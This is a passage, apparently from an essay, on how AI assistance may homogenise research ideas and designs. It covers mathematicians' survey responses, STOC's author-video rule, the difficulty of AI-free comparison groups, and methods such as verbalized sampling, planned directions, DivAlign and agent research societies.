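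The survey also suggests that AI could reduce the number of people who acquire these skills. Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* reports that 69.9% of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9% said it had risen. It also reports that 76.5% felt less motivated to do research because of AI.

These percentages may not represent young mathematicians in general. The survey spread through department mailing lists and group chats, and people who were worried about AI had more reason to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. Nearly all respondents answered before OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on October 6, so opinion may have changed since.

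Some mathematicians are less gloomy. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes conversations with more than 20 of them at a congress in July, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was not among the optimists and expected AI to become far better than people, very soon, at what professional mathematicians do now.

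### Explaining the paper on video

Some mathematicians think the purpose of research is understanding. In an open letter reported in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, 25 of them argue that solving problems is only a proxy for insight, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could harm the field. Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist quoted in *End of Civilization News*, thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI.

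For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. The rule protects understanding without restricting AI. STOC's reason, given in *Explaining the New Policies*, is that people can now generate papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them.

In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a 20 to 30 minute video of a talk given by an author who is visible on screen. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The conference also limits each author to five papers. Even so, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

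The rule is a sensible filter but a weak test, because an author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote, and viewers can't question a recording. Ten minutes of live questions would reveal more. Watching every video once would still be feasible, since it would take about 700 hours in total, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

The rule also shows that researchers can understand a result without having worked unassisted. An author can get a proof from a model and then study it until they could defend it at a blackboard, much as the two highest-scoring developers questioned the assistant about its code. For a researcher who does this, the main reasons to work unassisted are its other benefits.

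### A comparison group

Measuring how much AI has changed research requires knowing what researchers would have done without it. If 20 AI-assisted proposals on immigration have an average similarity of 0.8, AI may have made them more alike, or that may be the normal result of 20 people answering one question. To find out which, researchers need to compare them with proposals written without AI.

Records of AI use can't fill this gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have, while controlled studies can show people gaining skills but are small. Papers from before ChatGPT offer another baseline, but it becomes less useful for comparison every year as topics, data and methods change.

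Researchers who still avoid AI are a poor comparison group too, because they are becoming rare and unusual. *AI in peer review* (2025) describes a survey of 1,645 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, in which 87% of early-career researchers used AI tools. The remaining 13% may differ from the rest in field, confidence or attitude to risk, any of which could affect their research designs. A useful comparison group would be researchers chosen at random to work without AI for one project, including those who would rather use it.

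### How hard unassisted work is to verify

People assigned to work without AI often use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of that group used AI. In the second, with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The problem stopped only when the researchers moved to a platform that allowed screen recording.

AI's effect looks smaller when people in the comparison group secretly use it. If a share *c* of them use AI in the same way as the other group, the measured difference is 1 − *c* times the true one. With 25% cheating, a true gap of 17 points would appear as 12.75. A study would need about 1.8 times as many participants (1/0.75²) to detect the smaller gap equally reliably.

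Screen recording can show whether someone used AI during an hour of programming, but a research project lasts months and many of its ideas occur to people away from a computer. Software that detects AI-written text doesn't help either, because someone can take a design from a model and describe it in their own words. The remaining option is to ask authors to declare their AI use. STOC suggests that every paper include a paragraph on "AI methodology", even if only to state that the authors used none. The conference's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantive use but not minor copy-editing.

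*Math after AI* (2026) reports that a mathematician named Weinreich has called for departments to value "AI-free" papers more highly in promotion decisions. Such a policy would reward unassisted work, but it would also give researchers a reason to lie about using AI, making their declarations less trustworthy.

*Math after AI* also asks whether an AI-free paper could cite results that used AI. Similar questions arise at almost every step of a project. Search engines put AI summaries above their results, and a coding assistant that completes a line of code may also choose which regression to run. A researcher who avoids chatbots can still pick up an AI model's default study design from a colleague's paper.

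Researchers may receive AI's ideas even when they have chosen to work without them. A respondent to the mathematicians' survey belonged to a lab that had agreed to work on a problem with little AI involvement and no AI ideas. A visiting student heard about the work in progress, then privately sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof of one of the problems.

Complete isolation from AI is therefore unrealistic, but a comparison group doesn't require it. For research design, it would be enough to know that people settled the question and the design before consulting a model. They could file a dated plan, and supervisors could watch only the planning stage, which might mean two days of supervision instead of a year. An AI agent could then write all the code without invalidating the comparison, as long as it followed the plan.

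### The case for using AI

The most obvious drawback of working without AI is that it takes longer. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would once have taken weeks. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* compares two collaborations, one of which excluded AI on ethical grounds. In the other, ChatGPT generalised an existing algorithm, which the article's author says would have taken the human team months. Both collaborations produced important results, but the one without AI gave up that kind of help.

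People who avoid AI also search less widely. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model AI as a tool that searches more combinations of ideas than a person could, while people supply judgment where data are scarce. They assume, rather than find, that people remain indispensable there. But the claim that AI broadens search has some support, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that readers who came to arXiv from Bing opened newer and less cited papers after Bing added AI search.

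An author who refuses AI checks on principle may publish an error that a model would have found in minutes. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, 2026) describes using AI to proofread drafts as well as to prove and formalise theorems. STOC 2026 offered authors an optional AI check of their paper's mathematical rigour before submission. Authors can easily avoid the risk of missing such errors, because having AI check a finished proof doesn't influence the choice of what to prove.

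The formula for correlated errors can help a team decide when AI's speed matters more than the independence of unassisted work. Suppose AI lets a team complete three studies in the time that one unassisted study takes, and the errors of AI-assisted studies again have a correlation of 0.3. If nobody has studied the question before, the three are worth 1.9 independent studies and the unassisted one is worth 1, so the team should use AI. If 100 AI-assisted studies already exist, three more add almost nothing, while an unassisted study with a correlation of 0.1 with them raises the total from 3.3 to 3.7. Unassisted work is therefore most useful on questions that already have many AI-assisted studies, though researchers hoping to find something new may be least willing to do it there.

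All of this assumes that the unassisted study is different, and avoiding AI doesn't guarantee that. Models learned their default designs from human papers, and a researcher trained on the same papers may well choose the survey regression without AI. The correlation with the existing studies would then be close to 0.3, and the field would have waited three times as long for a study much like those it already had.

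## Methods for widening AI-assisted research

Most researchers will keep using AI, so they need ways to use it without all producing the same designs. The methods range from rewording a prompt to changing how funders distribute money. Most tests so far have used stories, slogans or product ideas, and many relied on automatic scores to check whether quality fell.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

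A researcher who asks a model for one design will usually get its default, the most typical answer. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. In this method, the researcher asks for several answers and their probabilities, for example "Propose five designs for testing whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, with their probabilities." Because the request is for a list with probabilities, even a typical response should cover several possibilities. The researcher can also ask only for answers with a probability below, say, 10%. In tests on one Gemini model, lowering this limit made the answers more varied.

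Zhang and colleagues had models write 30 poems, stories or jokes per prompt. The table shows the average cosine distance between the answers, multiplied by 100.

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and the probability of each, roughly doubled diversity for poems and jokes, but asking for a list without probabilities achieved between 59% and 89% of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear benefit from asking for probabilities. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, it scored 92.8% for coverage when the prompt only asked for all the answers and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

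Quality fell slightly. An LLM judge scored the larger models' answers 2.7 points lower than single answers, and the smaller models' answers 4.3 points lower. Having the model reason first nearly eliminated the drop. But an LLM judge's scores for poems are weak evidence about research designs, where an answer may be improbable because it wouldn't work.

A test with mathematics problems comes closer to measuring usefulness. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 problems written by GPT-4.1. The model averaged 26.1% on three mathematics tests when GPT-4.1 wrote the problems one at a time, 30.5% when it wrote them in lists, and 32.7% when it used verbalized sampling. Again, writing the problems in lists accounted for most of the improvement.

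Developers can also try to preserve variety during training, as *PRISM* (2026) does for mathematics and code, but someone using a commercial chatbot has to rely on the prompt.

### Planning the directions first

Telling a model to be original isn't enough. All the research agents that Tang and Yang tested had instructions to explore new directions, and their ideas still stayed close to the starting papers. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, have the model work out where the alternatives lie before it generates any ideas:

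1. One planning call gives the model the task and asks for exactly five broad directions. They must differ in content, not just in wording or tone, and each must allow many different answers.
2. A program divides 150 requests equally among the directions, 30 to each.
3. Each request contains the task and one direction, and returns one answer. In the best version, it also asks for an answer that stands out from others the model might give to the same task.

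The method is "anchorless" because no request includes earlier answers. For the immigration question, the directions might be existing surveys, survey experiments, refugee placement schemes, interviews, and records of how people vote.

Suppose the average distance between two ideas is 0.4 if they follow the same direction and 0.7 if they don't. Without planning, 110 of 150 ideas might follow one direction and ten might follow each of the other four. Then 55% of pairs share a direction, and the mean distance is 0.53. If planning spreads the ideas evenly, with 30 per direction, only 19% of pairs share a direction and the mean rises to 0.64, even though the ideas within each direction are no more varied than before.

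Ibrahim and colleagues tested three models on stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects. They compared the method with two others. One takes less compute and only adds the instruction to stand out. The other takes more compute and generates a first set of answers, then shows the model some of them when asking for new ones. The table shows how much each method raised the mean cosine distance.

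| Model | Instruction to stand out | Planned directions and instruction | Seeing earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

For GPT-5.4, planning the directions used 1.6 times as many tokens as ordinary requests, and showing earlier answers used 3.7 times as many. Seven or eight planned answers typically covered as wide a range of types as all 150 ordinary ones. Showing earlier answers prevented near-duplicates better, because two requests with the same planned direction can still return almost the same idea.

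The quality scores generally rose, but they all came from automatic measures rather than human raters. A slogan scored higher if it avoided phrases that other slogans used, so its score partly measured diversity. The main pattern held when an LLM judge scored the slogans for creativity instead.

Planning widens one researcher's list of ideas, but it may not make different researchers' choices more varied. The planning call runs at a temperature of zero, so people who ask the same question will probably get nearly the same five directions. If they all then pick the most feasible idea, they could still end up with similar ideas. To avoid this, each researcher could pick a direction at random and develop the best idea within it.

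Other ways of prompting have given mixed results. Writing plots under ten different personas kept stories varied, but *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that personas didn't reliably help with product ideas. More eccentric personas moved the ideas further from human ones, but the ideas still clustered. Starting a new session for each idea sharply reduced diversity. People working alone produced the most diverse ideas, followed by people who chose the problem and had AI propose the solution. This fits the evidence that models produce less varied ideas when they also choose the question.

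### Combining models

A second model adds variety only where its defaults differ from the first one's. Suppose a model proposes three designs with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Two requests then return the same design 54% of the time. Sending one request to another company's model with the same probabilities leaves that figure unchanged. If the other model instead proposes the second design most often, with probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%, the two answers match only 29% of the time.

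AI models have different defaults for some research choices and the same default for others. In the finance studies, combining models would have varied the measure of trading volume but not the tendency to fit a straight line. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* responds to such differences by training a router, a program that picks a model for each question.

Without a router, a researcher can send the question to each model several times and list the choices in the answers. Once another model adds no new choices, there is little point in trying more models. A weaker model may add variety by making mistakes, so its unusual choices need checking.

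### Thinking first and consulting AI afterwards

When people read a model's suggestions first, their own ideas can stay close to them. In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 people came up with supporting ideas for a piece of writing. The ideas of those who used a language model from the start had an average similarity of 0.90 to the model's ideas, compared with 0.65 for those who thought alone first. The second group also produced more ideas (5.6 against 3.9), though this difference could be due to chance. The diversity of ideas didn't differ significantly between the groups, but an experiment of this size could have missed a moderate effect.

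How the AI helps after people have written their own ideas also affects diversity. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment with 486 people, everyone wrote an idea before getting help. When the model led the revision, quality rose but diversity fell. Diversity also fell when the model only made suggestions, but not when it only asked questions. Researchers who have already written a design may therefore do better to ask the model for questions about it than for an improved version.

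Thinking first may also help people learn. In *Think first, ChatGPT later*, Wong and Qiu (2026) asked 196 students to improve a product. Some worked alone, some used ChatGPT freely, and some had to write their own ideas before using ChatGPT to develop them. Students who used ChatGPT freely produced the most creative solutions, and those who had to think first did no better than those who worked alone. All the students then invented a product without AI, and those who had thought first were more creative than both other groups. The experiment doesn't show whether this gain lasts.

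But seeing AI ideas first doesn't always make people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024), 844 people ranked a set of example ideas, then suggested creative uses for objects such as a tyre. The control group's examples came from people who had recently done the same task. In the other groups, ChatGPT had written a few or many of the examples, and these were sometimes labelled as AI-written. Each answer then became an example for later participants, in chains of 20.

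With many AI examples, people's ideas were more diverse than in the control group but no more creative. On a scale from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1 (no overlap), the gap in diversity was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without. With few AI examples, the gap was 0.11 without labels, and diversity did not reliably increase with labels.

Much of this result comes from the control group, whose ideas became more alike as each chain went on, apparently because people were copying one another, and AI examples interrupted the copying. In Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, unaided writers worked separately and had nobody to copy. AI ideas may therefore make a group's work more varied when its ideas are already converging, and less varied when its members would otherwise work independently. The experiments also presented AI ideas differently. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants saw them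 among examples they had to rank, while Doshi and Hauser's writers could request them as starting points for a story. A laboratory where everyone reads the same papers and attends the same meetings may resemble the copying group more than the separate writers.

### A procedure for one researcher

These results suggest a way to use a model's defaults without adopting them automatically:

1. Write a complete design alone, with the date, and list its choices.
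2. In new sessions, ask a model for a design ten times. Don't show it the draft or any papers.
3. Count how many of the ten designs share each choice in the draft.
4. For each choice that most of them share, write down a reason for it without mentioning what earlier studies did. If no good reason remains, the choice is there only because it is usual.

Suppose the draft for the immigration question is a survey regression. The results might look like this:

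| Choice in the draft | Model designs that share it | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and year effects | 9 of 10 | Without them, the analysis largely compares Sweden with the United States | Right, so keep |
| 13 rich countries | 7 of 10 | None | Usual, so add Eastern Europe |
| Foreign-born share of the population | 8 of 10 | Unclear, as people may react more to recent arrivals | Test both measures |
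| Existing survey data | 10 of 10 | Free and available now | Convenient, so look for a refugee placement scheme |

The researcher should also look for possibilities missing from both the draft and the model's designs. If all eleven predict that immigration lowers support, the researcher should state in the plan what result would count as no effect. Choices that appear only in the model's designs can be useful too, such as Claude Code's check that leaves out one country at a time.

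In machine learning, the first choices to examine are the model and the metric. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that agents' experiment plans often used common models and standard metrics where more tailored ones were possible. It also found that 78.4% of the agents' ideas recombined elements of the papers they were given, so the second step leaves papers out.

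Nobody has tested the whole procedure. It can't reveal a habit the researcher and the model share if the researcher has a plausible excuse for it. It could also lead people to drop sound choices just to be different. But it needs only ten short requests. Once the researcher has settled the design, AI can still criticise it and write the code.

### Matching ideas to people

A researcher working alone can't see what the model suggests to others. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this by choosing ideas for a whole group at once. In a pilot, they gave Claude Haiku the biographies and paper titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one research direction for each. Two pairs of researchers got nearly identical directions, all four on measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis.

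Swapping ideas among researchers at random would not be a good solution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions scored 0.765 for fit with the intended researcher but 0.594 for fit with the others. The other researchers would have found them harder to carry out and to judge critically, though about equally good for learning something new.

Their system, DivAlign, builds a more detailed profile from up to 15 of each researcher's papers and generates five candidate directions per person. The fit score *A* is the average of three ratings: whether the researcher could carry out the work, could understand the literature well enough to defend it, and would grow by doing it. The system then assigns one direction at a time, always picking the remaining researcher and candidate *d* with the highest value of

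$$A(r,d) - \lambda \max_{d' \in S} \mathrm{sim}(d,d')$$

where *S* is the set of directions already assigned, sim is cosine similarity and λ is 0.2. Suppose a researcher's best candidate has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.9 to a direction someone else has received. Its value is 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62. A second candidate with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.4 has a value of 0.68, so the system prefers it.

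Xu and colleagues tested DivAlign on profiles of 95 AI researchers. The table shows how similar each direction was, on average, to its closest neighbour in the group.

| Method | Similarity to closest neighbour | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Short profile, one idea | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Detailed profile, one idea | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Detailed profile, best-fitting of five | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| Detailed profile, DivAlign | 0.608 | 0.773 |

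Knowing more about each person improved the fit but didn't reduce overlap. Overlap fell only when each researcher had several candidate ideas, and fell further when the system took other people's ideas into account. A stronger model didn't reduce overlap. When each researcher received the best-fitting candidate, similarity to the closest neighbour was 0.689 with candidates from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.663 with candidates from Haiku.

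The fit scores are less trustworthy than the similarity scores because Haiku wrote the profiles and the candidates and then rated the fit, and the 95 researchers never rated their own suggestions. In a blind comparison, 16 AI researchers preferred DivAlign's sets of ideas to those from short profiles more often than not, including when they judged quality. That comparison doesn't show whether they would also prefer DivAlign's sets to the best-fitting candidates.

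Someone also has to know what everyone in the group is considering. A department or funder could arrange that, but rival laboratories may not want to share their plans.

### Institutions for research agents

Large groups of agents also need a way to avoid duplicating each other's work. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, propose organising thousands of agents like a scientific community. Persistent agents act as principal investigators and compete for computing time. A person, called the mayor, issues calls for proposals and sets budgets but doesn't assign tasks. Any agent may decline a call and explain why. Three AI judges score each proposal separately, one for method, one for value and one for boldness, and the best proposals receive grants.

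Several rules are meant to preserve variety. Agents called "mavericks" propose risky work, "followers" extend promising results, and "skeptics" try to replicate or refute earlier findings. Groups share results only at occasional conferences, so they have time to test different approaches before learning which one is ahead. They receive grants based on their proposals rather than their results, so they don't lose funding over a null result.

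Asaria and colleagues built such a society with about ten thousand agents. When asked to improve the pretraining of language models, the agents converged on one technique, building a large model from a smaller trained one. One group reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less compute, but the groups that tested the claim disagree. The boldness judge scored proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other judges did, either because few proposals were bold or because the judge was too harsh.

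Nobody has yet compared the society with independent agents using the same amount of computing, so its effect on diversity is unknown. Asaria and colleagues cite a small precedent in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget. Assigned roles may not be enough to keep a larger group varied. When safety researchers gave teams of alignment agents different starting ideas, the teams soon returned to similar methods.

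### Funding neglected data

Human funders face a similar problem. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* describes research by Yifan Qian and colleagues in which proposals written with more AI assistance were less novel, even when compared with others by the same scientist. A funder that wants variety could score each application's overlap with the others separately from its quality, much as DivAlign does.

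Funders can also change which topics are practical to study. If researchers favor topics with plentiful data, funding data on other topics could draw some of them away. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recommends funding new open datasets and asks how soon agents could identify the most important ones, in what it calls an "AI data stocktake". It also recommends more laboratory capacity, because agents have made hypotheses much easier to produce than to test. Without that capacity, researchers will often pass over an unusual idea that needs a new experiment in favor of a familiar one that needs only existing data.

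These are proposals, and the evidence from AlphaFold2 is mixed on whether new data lead scientists to study neglected topics. Google DeepMind also develops research agents, so it has a commercial interest in data that agents can use. An agent that chooses which datasets to fund may favour topics that already have many papers. Funders could guard against this by asking specialists to list neglected topics before consulting the agent.
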